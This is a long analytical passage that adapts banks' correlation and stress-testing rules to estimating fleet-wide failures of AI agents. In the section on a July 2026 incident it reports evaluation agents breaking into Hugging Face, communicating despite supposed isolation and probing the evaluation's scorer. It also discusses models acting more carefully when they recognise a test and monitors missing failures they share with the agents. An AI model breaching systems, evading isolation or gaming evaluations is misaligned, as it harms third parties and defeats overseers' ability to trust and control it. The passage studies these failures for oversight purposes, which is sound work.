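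The Basel Committee's current text, *Internal models approach*, requires a bank to search back to at least 2007 for the 12 months that are worst for its portfolio, and to repeat the search at least every quarter. The bank has to assess all relevant risk factors jointly, so that the estimate includes the stress period's correlations as well as its volatility. Historical simulation does this automatically, because it applies all the price changes from a past interval together. But a year has only about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is roughly six observations.

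Many of today's risk factors have no data from 2008, so the Committee provides a scaling formula. The bank selects a reduced set of factors with a long history and calculates

ES = ES(reduced set, stress) × max[ES(full set, now) ÷ ES(reduced set, now), 1].

Suppose the reduced set gives an ES of $300 million in the stress year and $100 million now, and the full set gives $120 million now. The requirement is $300 million × 120/100, or $360 million. The calculation assumes that the factors without crisis data would get worse in the same proportion as the rest.

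The ratio cannot go below 1. Some factors outside the reduced set may belong to hedges, which could lower the full-set ES to, say, $80 million. Without the limit, the requirement would then fall to $240 million because of hedges that the bank has never observed in a crisis.

A coverage test prevents the bank from choosing too small a set. Over the previous 12 weeks, the current ES of the reduced set must average at least 75% of the full-set figure. In the example it is 83%. The test limits the scaling ratio to about 1.33, so the formula can fill moderate gaps in the data but not large ones.

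Factors with too few real prices to model need a separate stress scenario. If the bank cannot produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss.

The Committee also corrected the assumption that a bank can always sell or hedge its positions within ten days. Positions in markets that become illiquid under stress now have horizons of up to 120 days.

The Committee set January 2023 as the starting date, but its standards bind a bank only after national or EU authorities adopt them. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States missed that date, and their banks kept using stressed VaR.

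### Correlations between defaults

Banks use a separate model for defaults on their trading positions, with a 99.9% VaR over one year. Defaults are too rare for a bank to measure how often two companies fail together, so the Basel Committee requires it to infer the correlation from share prices or credit spreads (the extra interest that investors demand from a risky borrower), which change daily. The data must cover at least ten years and include a period of stress. The bank also may not choose high correlations for portfolios where they reduce its capital requirement and low ones elsewhere.

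A long period gives a more precise estimate of correlation, but the calm years can pull it well below the crisis level. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 in nine years and 0.8 in the tenth, when volatility doubles. Pooling all ten years gives the crisis year four times the weight of a calm one, because variance is the square of volatility. The pooled correlation is (9 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ (9 + 4), or about 0.38, which is less than half the crisis value.

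The Committee accepts that nobody can validate a one-in-a-thousand-year estimate by comparing it with what happened. It requires indirect checks, such as stress tests and varying the assumptions. These checks must not be limited to events that have already occurred.

### What VaR misses in a fleet

A fleet-wide failure is more like a wave of defaults than a fall in prices, and default risk is where the Committee kept VaR. A theorem by Nagaraj and Lee shows why this would be dangerous for a fleet. They write the harm caused by agent k in a period as

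Lₖ = aₖJ + ξₖ.

The common shock J equals M with probability q and is otherwise zero. The loading aₖ measures how strongly the shock affects agent k and averages 1 across the fleet. The private part ξₖ is independent between agents, with mean μ and finite variance.

In a large fleet, the private parts average out to μ. The average harm per agent is then μ + M in a period with the shock and μ in any other. Now let ES average the worst share s of periods, with q no larger than s. Every shock period falls within that worst share and makes up q/s of it, so as the fleet grows,

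ES → μ + Mq/s.

The expected harm is only μ + Mq. The gap between ES and expected harm, Mq(1−s)/s, does not shrink as the operator adds agents. Without the shock, ES approaches μ and the gap disappears.

Take a fleet of 10,000 in which each instance fails independently with probability 0.1%, and add a shock that makes every instance fail in 0.05% of periods:

| Measure | Without the shock | Added by the shock |
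|---|---|---|
| Average failures | 10 | about 5 |
| 99.9% VaR | about 21 | about 1 |
| 97.5% ES | about 18 | about 200, or 2% of the fleet |
| 99.9% ES | about 22 | about 5,000, or half the fleet |

VaR barely moves because the shock is rarer than the one-in-a-thousand cut-off. If the shock's probability rose from 0.05% to 0.11%, VaR would jump from 22 to 10,000. An operator who relied on VaR would get almost no warning before it jumped to its worst possible value, and the change in probability behind the jump would be too small to detect. ES rises in proportion to the shock's probability until it equals the size of the whole fleet.

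The confidence level matters as much as the choice of measure. ES at 97.5% averages losses over the worst 2.5% of periods, most of which are merely bad, so the rare catastrophic period is diluted. That level may suit a trading portfolio, whose losses usually grow gradually, but it's a poor choice for a fleet that could fail all at once. A fleet operator should also report ES at 99.9%.

The 99.9% figure depends heavily on q, which is very hard to measure. As the previous section showed, 3,000 different conditions without a fleet-wide failure only rule out values of q above about 0.1%, and if q is 0.1%, the 99.9% ES is the entire fleet. Bringing the upper bound on the ES down to half the fleet would take about 6,000 different conditions without such a failure. Testing under ordinary conditions is a slow way to rule out a catastrophe, which is a good reason to start from conditions already known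 to cause trouble.

### A library of stress episodes

An operator of AI agents can adapt the banks' method by keeping a library of stress episodes. Each episode is a saved copy of everything a group of agents faced during a bad period, including their tasks, files, tools, permissions and messages. The procedure has five steps.

1. Save each episode in which many agents failed, or nearly failed, for a shared reason. Include outages, misleading shared instructions and faulty updates. Add incidents that other operators have published.
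2. Replay every episode on each new model version before release, with many instances per episode and in a sealed copy of the environment.
3. Keep the parts of an episode together. If an outage blocked the agents and overloaded the human reviewers in the same hour, the replay should include both.
4. Run each replay for as long as the operator would need to notice the failures and stop the fleet under those conditions.
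5. Record the failure rate in each episode, take the worst one for the current fleet, and scale it for failure modes that the library doesn't cover.

Step 3 corresponds to the Committee's joint assessment. Nagaraj and Lee use the same idea in a vulnerability index for fleets, which subtracts the harm that controls can prevent or reverse from the harm that agents can cause. In their model, stress increases the harm agents can cause, because they use access that normally lies idle, and reduces the harm that controls can prevent or reverse, because human review reaches capacity. A test that changes only one of the two will make the fleet look safer than it is.

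Step 4 applies the lesson of the longer selling horizons. An operator who can normally halt a fleet in five minutes may need an hour during an outage that also affects the people and systems needed to halt the fleet.

The scaling in step 5 works as it does for banks. Suppose 4% of instances fail in the worst replay, all through failure modes that the library covers. In current ordinary operation, 0.10% of instances fail through those modes and 0.15% through all modes, including some that first appeared with the latest model. The scaled estimate is 4% × (0.15% ÷ 0.10%) = 6%, or 600 failures in a fleet of 10,000 instead of 400.

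With these round numbers, the covered modes account for only 67% of current failures, below the 75% that the banks' coverage test requires. An operator who followed the banking rule would have to add episodes that trigger the new modes before relying on the estimate.

The test is this strict because the formula assumes that the new modes react to stress as the old ones do, which here means a fortyfold increase. If the new modes, at 0.05%, did not react to stress, the total would be about 4.05%. If they increased a hundredfold, it would be 9%. For a failure mode that nobody has tested under stress, the operator's safest choice is to follow the banks' rule of last resort and assume that every instance exposed to that mode will fail.

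The length of the window also needs to change, and the natural choice for a fleet is the length of the episode. Banks use 12 months even when the crisis was shorter, but agents can fail together within an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 99.9% VaR calculated from a year of hourly data would not reflect a single one-hour outage.

An operator can replay a situation from a past period of stress thousands of times to see how the current model reacts. A bank can apply the price changes of 2008 to its current positions, but it cannot rerun 2008 with today's traders.

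Replay also measures the failure rate under bad conditions directly, without assuming a correlation, so the operator can use it to check the one-factor formula. If 4% of instances fail in an episode that occurs once in 1,000 periods, and the long-run failure rate is 0.1%, the matching latent correlation is about 0.26. But if such an episode occurs once in 100 periods, no latent correlation fits, because the formula's worst case at that frequency never exceeds about 2.1% for any ρ. The operator would then know that the normal distribution is wrong for this fleet and should use the replay results instead.

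Defaults are rare, so banks estimate their correlation from share prices. An operator of AI agents could similarly estimate correlation from the actions a monitor blocks, which are far more common than harmful actions that succeed. Blocked actions may cluster differently from the ones that get through, so the operator should check the estimate against real incidents where there are enough of them.

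### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a stress episode

An obvious candidate for such a library is an incident from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August 2026. It reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

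About 58% of the agents took part. In the one-factor model with an average failure rate of 0.1%, a share that large would occur about once in 400,000 periods if the latent correlation were 0.5, and less than once in 500 million if it were 0.3. The comparison is only illustrative, because agents in a cybersecurity evaluation probably have a much higher average rate of harmful action than agents doing office work. Still, an operator who set the model's inputs from ordinary periods would have considered such an event practically impossible.

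The incident counts as one condition, however many agents took part. An operator replaying it should use both isolated and connected instances, as in the experiments described earlier, to see how much the agents' messages contributed. A replay that assumed isolation would leave out part of what happened, because isolation was one of the things that failed.

For a company whose agents process invoices, the incident is useful as evidence that a large share of a fleet can join in one harmful course of action without being told to, and that separation between agents can break down at the same time. The 58% figure is not a forecast for that company's fleet.

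### Where replay falls short

Banks can use data from 2007 because a fall in share prices still affects a portfolio in much the same way. AI models change much faster. If an operator records four serious episodes a year and replaces its model every four months, each version adds only one or two episodes to the library, and most of the library describes failures of models no longer in use. Replaying those episodes shows whether the new version has inherited old weaknesses, but it may not trigger weaknesses that are new to that version.

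Developers also train their models to avoid known failures, so a new version can do well on a published incident because it has learned that particular case, while the underlying tendency remains. The operator can reduce this problem by withholding some episodes from the developers and changing the details of the others. If the model fails much more often on the altered or unseen episodes than on the published ones, it has probably learned the particular cases and kept the underlying tendency.

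A model may also be more careful in a replay than in real work if it notices signs of a test, such as old dates or services that respond too neatly. To check for this, the operator can replay ordinary days along with the stress episodes. If instances fail in 0.10% of real ordinary episodes but only 0.02% of replayed ones, the replay misses four out of five failures. Multiplying the stress result by five may not correct for this, because the model may recognise a dramatic episode as a test more easily than a dull one. For the same reason, the stress result could be too low even if the two ordinary rates match.

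The library shows how many agents fail in a given episode but not how often such episodes will occur, and ES depends on both. The operator still has to estimate the frequency from its own logs or from other companies' incidents, and both will contain very few severe cases.

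## Raising the assumed correlation and keeping the worst result

Past data and replays show how strongly failures moved together before, but the correlation may be different next time, and the estimate may have been wrong. After 2008 regulators therefore also wrote rules meant to guard against both problems. Some make a bank repeat its calculation with higher and lower correlations and hold capital for the worst result. Others limit how much diversification credit a bank can claim, whatever its data show.

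### Correlation trading books

Some banks trade products whose value depends directly on correlation. The main example is a tranche, a slice of the losses on a pool of loans or bonds. The holder of a junior tranche bears the losses from the first few defaults, while the holder of a senior tranche loses money only if many borrowers default. A higher correlation hurts the senior holder by making years with many defaults more likely, and helps the junior holder by making years with no defaults more likely. A bank that has bought one tranche and sold another can lose money when the correlation changes, even if the average number of defaults stays the same.

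In 2009 the Basel Committee was not convinced that banks' models captured the risks of such products, and it imposed standard charges on most of them. The exception was for portfolios of actively traded tranches and similar contracts, where a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use a comprehensive risk measure. This was the bank's own estimate of all the price risks in the portfolio, including the order in which borrowers default, changes in the correlation implied by market prices, and the cost of adjusting hedges. The bank had to calculate the measure at least weekly and hold capital for the larger of the latest figure and the 12-week average, subject to a minimum tied to the standard charge.

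A bank that uses the measure must also run prescribed stress tests every week. Each test takes the changes in credit conditions during one of five periods between June 2007 and June 2009 and applies them to the current portfolio. Credit spreads rose sharply in three of the periods and fell sharply in the other two. The tests cover both directions because a portfolio of offsetting positions can lose money in either. The bank repeats each test with one, two, three and four sudden defaults among the companies whose failure would cost it most, and assumes that it recovers nothing from them. It cannot assume that its traders adjust their hedges during the test. If the tests show a material shortfall in the measure, the bank must tell its supervisor promptly, and the supervisor may impose a further charge.

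The Basel Committee has since removed the exception. *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, its current rulebook for risk-weighted assets (the total against which banks measure their capital), requires the standardised approach for all securitisation positions, including tranches. Banks can therefore no longer use their own models for the products most sensitive to correlation.

### Shocks of 25%

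Basel III, the package of reforms that began in 2010, also multiplies the correlation in the one-factor formula for credit risk by 1.25 for loans to certain financial institutions, including regulated ones with at least $100 billion in assets. These firms lend to one another and hold similar assets, so they tend to get into trouble together.

For borrowers with a default probability of 0.1%, raising the correlation by 25%, from 0.20 to 0.25, increases the share that defaults in the 99.9% worst case by about a third, from 2.8% to 3.7%.

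The standardised approach for trading positions also multiplies correlations by 1.25, but it tests lower correlations too. The bank measures how much each position would gain or lose from a small change in each risk factor, and multiplies the result by a prescribed risk weight. It then combines the weighted amounts using the earlier formula for two trading desks, with correlations that the Committee prescribes. A hedge counts as a negative amount.

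The bank does this three times. The medium scenario uses the prescribed correlations, the high scenario multiplies them all by 1.25, up to a maximum of 1, and the low scenario reduces them. Within each scenario, the bank adds up its charges across all classes of risk, and it then uses the largest of the three totals.

Suppose a bank has two positions of $100 million in one risk class that lose money together, and in another class a $100 million position with a hedge of the same size. If the prescribed correlation is 0.6 in both classes, the charges in millions of dollars are:

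| Scenario | Correlation | Two positions that lose together | Position with a hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.45 | 170 | 105 | 275 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 179 | 89 | 268 |
| High | 0.75 | 187 | 71 | 258 |

The low scenario sets the charge here because the hedge is more sensitive to correlation than the other pair is. But the rule moves every correlation in the same direction, so it doesn't test cases where one rises and another falls. If the first correlation rose to 0.75 while the second fell to 0.45, the charge would be $292 million, more than in any of the three scenarios.

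A 25% shock is also modest compared with what can happen in a crisis. The Basel Committee noted that some correlations had come close to 1 or −1 for several days during past market disturbances.

### Half credit for diversification

Banks that use their own models face a different limit. They calculate expected shortfall (ES) from a stress period once with whatever correlations they find between broad risk classes, such as shares, interest rates and currencies. They then calculate it for each class separately and add up the results, which allows no diversification between classes. The Basel Committee gives each calculation a weight of one half:

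requirement = 0.5 × (ES with diversification) + 0.5 × (sum of the separate ES figures).

If two classes each have an ES of $100 million and the bank's model gives a combined $155 million, the requirement is about $177 million. The bank gets half the diversification credit its model calculates. This has the same effect as raising the correlation from 0.2 to about 0.57, a much larger increase than 25%. Even if the model treated the two classes as perfect hedges, with a combined ES of zero, the bank would still need $100 million.

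An operator could use the same rule for two fleets that run on different models. Suppose each fleet has 5,000 instances with a 0.1% failure probability and a latent correlation of 0.3. The 99.9% worst case is 237 failures for each fleet, or 474 if both have their worst periods together. If the fleets are independent, the combined worst case is about 315. Half credit gives about 395. Half credit is a reasonable starting point until someone measures how many harmful actions different models share, but for fleets one half is a convention with no data behind it.

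### Risk factors with too few observations

A model can estimate a correlation only for risk factors with enough data. The Basel Committee therefore has banks count real prices for each factor, meaning prices from transactions or from quotes at which someone has committed to trade. A factor passes if it has at least 100 real prices in the past 12 months, or at least 24 with no fewer than four in any 90-day period. A bank can count at most one price per day.

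A risk factor must pass the count, but supervisors can still reject its data as unrepresentative. A factor that fails gets a separate stress scenario, which must be at least as severe as the 97.5% expected shortfall in a stress period. The bank can assume zero correlation only between risks specific to individual companies, and only if it shows its supervisor that this is appropriate. For other factors, a fixed formula determines how much diversification the bank can recognize.

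In a crisis, trading can dry up and many factors may fail the count at once. Supervisors can then make an exception and let banks keep modelling those factors, but the Committee says this should not reduce capital requirements.

For agents, the one-a-day rule corresponds to counting conditions instead of runs, but the counts of 24 and 100 do not transfer. A share price moves every day, so 100 prices contain a lot of information about its movements. A failure mode may not appear in 100 conditions. Observing 100 conditions without a failure only rules out fleet-wide failure rates above about 3%, and observing 24 only rules out rates above about 12%.

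### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

In 2012, just after the deadline for the first Basel reforms, the US bank JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives run from London, in a case known as the "London Whale". The bank had authorised the positions. Much of the loss arose because positions meant to offset each other stopped doing so.

*A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing* (Packham and Woebbeking, 2019) reconstructs the case from public documents. JPMorgan built the portfolio in 2011 to hedge against losses on its ordinary lending. It consisted of contracts on credit indices, each covering 125 companies. Buying protection on an index is like buying insurance against defaults, and selling protection is like issuing that insurance.

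By the end of 2011 managers thought credit conditions were improving and wanted to reduce the portfolio's risk-weighted assets. The traders estimated that selling the positions outright would cost up to $590 million. Instead they added positions in the opposite direction, for example by buying protection for short periods and selling it for longer ones. The new positions nominally cancelled much of the risk of the old ones, but the portfolio grew to about $157 billion in net face value by 23 March 2012, 260% more than in September 2011. On one widely traded ten-year index, JPMorgan had sold about half of the net protection in the market.

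The traders relied heavily on a measure of how much the portfolio would gain or lose if every credit spread rose by 10% at once. A portfolio can score close to zero on this measure and still be very risky, because the measure assumes all spreads move together. The bank also monitored VaR, which includes correlations, but as far as Packham and Woebbeking could establish, the bank did not consider that the correlations might change.

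On 23 March a senior executive ordered the traders to stop trading, and losses rose rapidly. Packham and Woebbeking cite Cont and Wagalath, who found that the correlation between two successive series of the same US index broke down just after trading stopped. Cont and Wagalath attributed the break to JPMorgan's own trades, which had moved prices because the positions were so large.

Correlation was only part of the problem, and official investigations emphasised poor management, misreported positions and spreadsheet errors. Still, the case shows a weakness in stressed calibration. If correlations are high in the chosen stress period, hedges look more reliable, and a portfolio like this one can look safer under stress than in normal conditions.

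### Searching for the worst plausible correlation

Packham and Woebbeking wanted a test that could find such a weakness. With 93 positions there are 4,278 pairwise correlations, too many to change one at a time. Changing them arbitrarily can also produce a mathematically impossible set of correlations. If A moves closely with B, and B with C, then A and C cannot move in opposite directions.

They solved this by linking every correlation to a few characteristics of the positions. The correlation between positions i and j is

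cᵢⱼ = exp[−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β₅d₅)].

Each d measures how much the two positions differ in one characteristic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five characteristics are region, credit quality, maturity, index series, and whether the position covers a whole index or a tranche. Each β measures how much a difference in that characteristic weakens the correlation. On 23 March 2012 the β for credit quality was 0.37, so two positions that differed only in credit quality had a correlation of exp(−0.37), or about 0.69. Doubling that β would lower the correlation to 0.48. The β for index series was only 0.05, so different series of an index were almost perfectly correlated.

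The method then has three steps:

1. Estimate the five β values from the previous 250 trading days, and repeat this every day to see how they vary.
2. Measure how unusual a new set of β values would be, using the Mahalanobis distance. For a single value, this is the number of standard deviations from its average. For several, it also takes account of how they usually move together. If two values normally rise together, a scenario in which one rises and the other falls is further from the average than one in which both rise by the same amounts.
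3. Search all sets of β values within a chosen distance for the one that gives the highest VaR. If the five values are normally distributed, a distance of about 3.9 covers 99% of cases.

For the JPMorgan portfolio, they obtained these one-day 99% VaR figures:

| Scenario | VaR with correlations stressed | VaR with correlations and volatility stressed |
|---|---|---|
| No stress | $339 million | $355 million |
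| Worst within the 99% plausibility limit | $381 million (+12%) | $617 million (+74%) |
| Worst with no limit on correlations | $621 million (+83%) | $1,253 million (+253%) |

The right-hand column uses a distribution with more extreme losses, so its starting figure is slightly higher. The VaR figures cover one day, so they are not forecasts of the full $6.2 billion loss, which built up over a longer period. But even the unstressed $339 million was about twice the VaR JPMorgan reported.

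The plausibility limit excluded much of what went wrong. Nothing in the historical data suggested that two series of the same index would separate, so a search based on that data treated this as nearly impossible. Packham and Woebbeking acknowledge that the actual risk was closer to the unlimited scenario. With the limit removed, the difference between index series became the main source of risk, which matches the break that Cont and Wagalath found. The unlimited search doesn't give a probability for its scenario, so it is a poor basis for setting capital, but it can identify the assumption a portfolio depends on most.

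Packham and Woebbeking also tested an artificial portfolio with no hedges, 32 equally volatile assets and an average correlation of 0.3. The worst scenario within a 95% limit raised the average correlation to about 0.56 and VaR by 33%. The 0.26 increase in correlation is more than three times what the regulatory multiplier of 1.25 would give.

The same method could describe agents by how much they differ in model, instructions, tools and tasks. The formula gives identical positions a correlation of 1, but chance still affects two identical agents separately. Their latent correlation would therefore have to start at a lower figure, such as 0.3, and fall as they became less alike. In a fleet that runs on one model with the same instructions, most of the differences are zero, so the correlations depend almost entirely on the starting figure.

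### Shocking the latent correlation of a fleet

For the running example of 10,000 instances with a 0.1% failure probability, the 25% shocks give:

| Scenario | Latent correlation | 99.9% worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Low (25% lower) | 0.225 | 325 failures |
| Base | 0.300 | 474 failures |
| High (25% higher) | 0.375 | 649 failures |

These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has calibrated either multiplier to AI agents. The credit-risk multiplier applies to the same kind of parameter as the latent correlation, but the Committee chose it for loans to financial firms. The trading-book multiplier applies to correlations between changes in market prices, which are a different quantity.

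A 25% shock is too small for a fleet. Most tests use so few conditions that an operator could easily estimate a latent correlation of 0.1 when the true value is 0.3. The estimated worst case would then be 130 failures, when the true worst case is 474. A 25% shock would raise the correlation to 0.125 and the worst case to only 164. The shock would have to triple the correlation to cover the error.

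Banks can use a narrower shock than a fleet operator can, because they have decades of daily prices and because regulators set the correlations in the standardised approach. A fleet operator has only a short record, from a model that may be replaced within months.

The operator should also raise the failure rate and the correlation together, since an outage or a faulty update can increase both. If the average failure rate doubles to 0.2% and the latent correlation stays at 0.3, the worst case is about 780 failures. If the correlation also rises to 0.375, the worst case is about 1,060 failures, more than twice the base figure.

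### When a lower correlation is more dangerous

Harmful actions by different agents add up and do not cancel out, so a fleet has no direct equivalent of a hedged portfolio. But its controls work somewhat like a hedge, since a monitor that blocks harmful actions is useful only if it blocks more of them when agents attempt more.

Suppose that attempted and blocked actions each vary from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 100, and their correlation is 0.9. The number of actions that get through is attempts minus blocks, and its standard deviation is √(2 × 100² × 0.1), or about 45. If the correlation falls to 0.5, that standard deviation rises to 100. The correlation could fall because human reviewers reach capacity and cannot block more, or because the monitor runs on the same model as the agents and misses the actions that the model's flaw produces. An operator should therefore test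 a higher correlation between agents' failures together with a lower correlation between attempts and blocks. The banks' three scenarios would miss this combination because they move all correlations in the same direction.

Lower correlation can also be worse when the operator cares about a small number of failures. Suppose a team of reviewers can repair 20 failures per period, while 500 would force the company to shut down its service. The probability of exceeding each limit is:

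| Latent correlation | More than 20 failures | More than 500 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 13% | less than one in a million |
| 0.3 | 11% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.32% |

Of these four correlations, 0.1 is the worst for the reviewers, but 0.5 is the worst for the company. At 0.5, failures cluster in fewer periods, so they exceed the reviewers' capacity less often, but by far more when they do. An operator who tested only the highest correlation would underestimate how often the reviewers need help.

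In the London Whale case, JPMorgan's trades were large enough to change the correlations the bank relied on. A large fleet of agents can also create its own common factor. If a login service slows down and 10,000 agents retry at once, the retries can turn a brief delay into an outage. A test with 100 instances would not show this, so the operator should repeat some tests at or near full scale.

### Setting the width of the shock

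The width of the shock should depend on how well the operator knows the correlation. One procedure is:

1. Take the estimated outcome correlation and its 95% interval.
2. Convert the estimate and both ends of the interval to latent correlations.
3. Calculate the worst case at several points across the interval and keep the largest.
4. If the interval is narrower than 25% either side of the estimate, use 25% anyway, since the next model version may differ from the one tested.

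Suppose the outcome correlation is 0.01, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.03. The latent correlation is then about 0.26 (about 0.1 to 0.41), and the worst case is about 390 failures (130 to 740). The operator should plan for 740. A 25% shock to the central estimate would give only about 530.

Testing more conditions narrows the interval and lowers the figure the operator has to plan for, which gives the operator a reason to measure better. The procedure does not protect against a condition that nobody thought to test. For that, the operator can use the unlimited search to find which assumed difference between agents would raise the worst case most if it disappeared. For example, if two groups of agents count as separate because they use different tools, the operator should check what happens if both sets of tools depend on the same login service.

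The operator should sometimes skip the estimate and assume full dependence, meaning that if one exposed instance fails, all of them do. This is appropriate when the failure mode has appeared in too few conditions to give a useful interval. It is also appropriate when a single event, such as a faulty update or a wrong line in a shared instruction file, reaches every instance in the same way, unless tests show that only some instances act on it.

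Setting the latent correlation close to 1 in the one-factor formula is the wrong way to find the worst result, because the 99.9% VaR eventually falls as correlation rises. If each of 10,000 instances fails with a probability of 0.01%, the VaR is 77 failures at a latent correlation of 0.3 and about 190 at 0.7, but only 8 at 0.95 and zero at 0.99. At these last two correlations, nearly all the failures occur in the worst 0.1% of periods, which VaR leaves out. The 99.9% ES averages over those periods and rises to 1,000 failures under full dependence.

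The ES still depends on an uncertain failure probability, so the number of exposed instances is the safer figure under full dependence. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 instances have permission to delete records, the operator should plan for all 2,000 deleting the wrong records in the same period.

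## Running a stress test on a fleet, forwards and in reverse

Counting the exposed instances gives an upper limit on the damage, but that limit is often very high. A supervisory stress test describes one severe scenario in detail and works out what every bank would lose in it. The scenario specifies how far each of the main causes of loss moves, so nobody has to estimate how strongly they move together.

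### The 2009 test

In February 2009, US supervisors began testing the 19 largest US banking groups, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. They wrote two scenarios for the next two years, one based on economists' consensus forecast and one with a deeper recession. Each bank estimated its own losses in both. Supervisors gave them all the same guide ranges for loss rates, such as 18% to 20% on credit cards in the deeper recession, and banks had to produce evidence to go outside them. Supervisors then compared the banks' figures with their own benchmarks and set the final estimates, including 22.5% for credit cards.

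According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the deeper recession would cost the 19 banks about $599 billion. They would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans over two years, more than US banks lost in the worst years of the 1930s. Ten of the banks together needed another $185 billion of high-quality capital to stay above the supervisors' targets. Asset sales, restructured capital and better earnings in early 2009 had cut this to about $75 billion by the time the results came out. All 19 banks had capital ratios above the ordinary minimums at the end of 2008, so the shortfall was not visible in those ratios.

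Supervisors usually keep their findings about individual banks confidential, but they published these because investors' uncertainty about hidden losses was itself damaging the banks. A bank that fell short had a month to write a plan and until November to carry it out. If it could not raise enough capital privately, it could apply for government capital. Without that support, publishing a bad result might have started a run on the bank.

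### The annual tests

The Federal Reserve now projects each bank's losses with its own models, using data that the banks supply. In the 2026 test, it simulated nine quarters of severe recession for 32 banks. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) puts their combined losses at $708 billion. Their revenue after expenses, $719 billion, would roughly cover the losses, but the losses come first. The banks' combined ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets falls from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter, then recovers to 12.7% by the ninth. The low point matters more than the end point because a bank that runs out of capital in the fourth quarter would fail before the recovery.

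The result normally determines a bank's stress capital buffer. The buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If the ratio falls by 3 percentage points and dividends come to 0.5 points, the buffer is 3.5%. The bank must hold this on top of the general minimum of 4.5%.

The European Banking Authority usually coordinates a similar test every two years. Banks calculate their own losses by a common method, and supervisors challenge the figures and consider them when setting capital expectations. A bank that calculates its own losses can include details that an outside model misses, but it has a reason to choose mild assumptions. The Bank of England tested the largest UK banks annually from 2014 and now runs its main test every two years.

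### What a scenario does about correlation

The Federal Reserve (2026) lists these changes as the main ones in its last two scenarios:

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises to 10% | Rises to 10% |
| Economic output, peak to trough | Falls 7.8% | Falls 4.6% |
| House prices | Fall 33% | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Fall 30% | Fall 39% |
| Share prices | Fall 50% | Fall 58% |
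| Extra interest on BBB-rated company bonds | Rises to 5.0 points | Rises to 5.7 points |
| Three-month government interest rate | Falls to 0.1% | Falls to 0.1% |
| Ten-year government interest rate | Falls to 1.0% | Falls to 2.3% |

The scenario specifies that shares and property both fall sharply in the same recession, instead of specifying correlations. In the one-factor model, this is like choosing a bad value of the common factor and calculating the losses at that value.

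This only works for the variables the scenario states. Packham (2023), in *Risk factor aggregation and stress testing*, describes the classical way to fill in the rest. The analyst moves a few core factors and estimates the others from their past relationship with the core ones:

expected move of the others = usual average + Σᵤₛ Σₛₛ⁻¹ × (stressed value of the core factors − their usual average).

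Σₛₛ holds the variances and covariances of the core factors, and Σᵤₛ holds their covariances with the others. For two equally volatile factors that average zero, the formula multiplies the stated move by the correlation. If shares fall by 50%, the second factor falls by 15% when the correlation is 0.3, but by 40% if the correlation rises to 0.8 in a crisis. An analyst who uses correlations from a calm period to fill in the rest of a severe scenario will repeat the error the scenario was meant to avoid. The models that estimate credit card losses from unemployment have a similar weakness, because they too depend on past relationships.

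Banks with large trading operations face two further components. The first, the global market shock, is a sudden change in a large set of market prices, rates and spreads, which the bank applies to its trading positions. Again, the scenario specifies the joint move without stating the correlations. The second component assumes that the market shock is followed by the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost the bank most. In the 2026 test, these components accounted for $37 billion of losses at ten banks, or 5% of all losses in the test. In 2009, trading and counterparty losses made up 17% of the total.

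The counterparty component tests each bank against the default that would cause that bank the largest loss. It doesn't test how one firm's failure would affect all the banks that trade with it. A fleet operator who applied the same method to each agent separately would miss the case in which every agent loses the same service.

### Banks that passed and then failed

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later, the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. In the July 2011 test, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia kept a core capital ratio of 10.4% under stress, twice the pass mark. The test measured whether a bank had enough capital to absorb losses, but by October Dexia had run out of short-term funding, and governments broke it up.

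Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, before it had ever taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. It was due to take its first in 2024. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The test would probably have missed the bank's exposure to rising rates, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 both had long-term rates falling, which makes such bonds more valuable.

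Rates also fall in the 2025 and 2026 scenarios. In the 2026 results, other comprehensive income, which includes unrealised gains on securities, adds $42.6 billion at the banks that count it. Falling rates are a defensible assumption, since central banks usually cut rates in a recession. But a test with one main scenario can only reveal weaknesses to that scenario, however severe it is.

The interest rate path may also explain part of the mild result in 2026. The 1.6-point fall in the capital ratio was the smallest since 2020, and The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes it to higher rates in the scenario rather than better loans. The Federal Reserve's account partly supports this. Higher rates increased the banks' projected interest income but reduced the gains on bonds, and recent growth in lending also helped. The comparison between years is imperfect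 because most smaller participants take the test every other year, and only 22 banks took it in 2025. *DFAST 2026* (2026), a Risk.net analysis, avoids this problem by comparing each bank's result with its previous one. Of the 30 banks with an earlier result, 23 lost less capital than before.

A repeated test can also become predictable. In 2015, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the Federal Reserve's 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. Stable portfolios may explain some of this, and a bank that is risky one year should look risky the next. But a test that mostly repeats last year's ranking adds little information, and banks can learn which assets it treats leniently.

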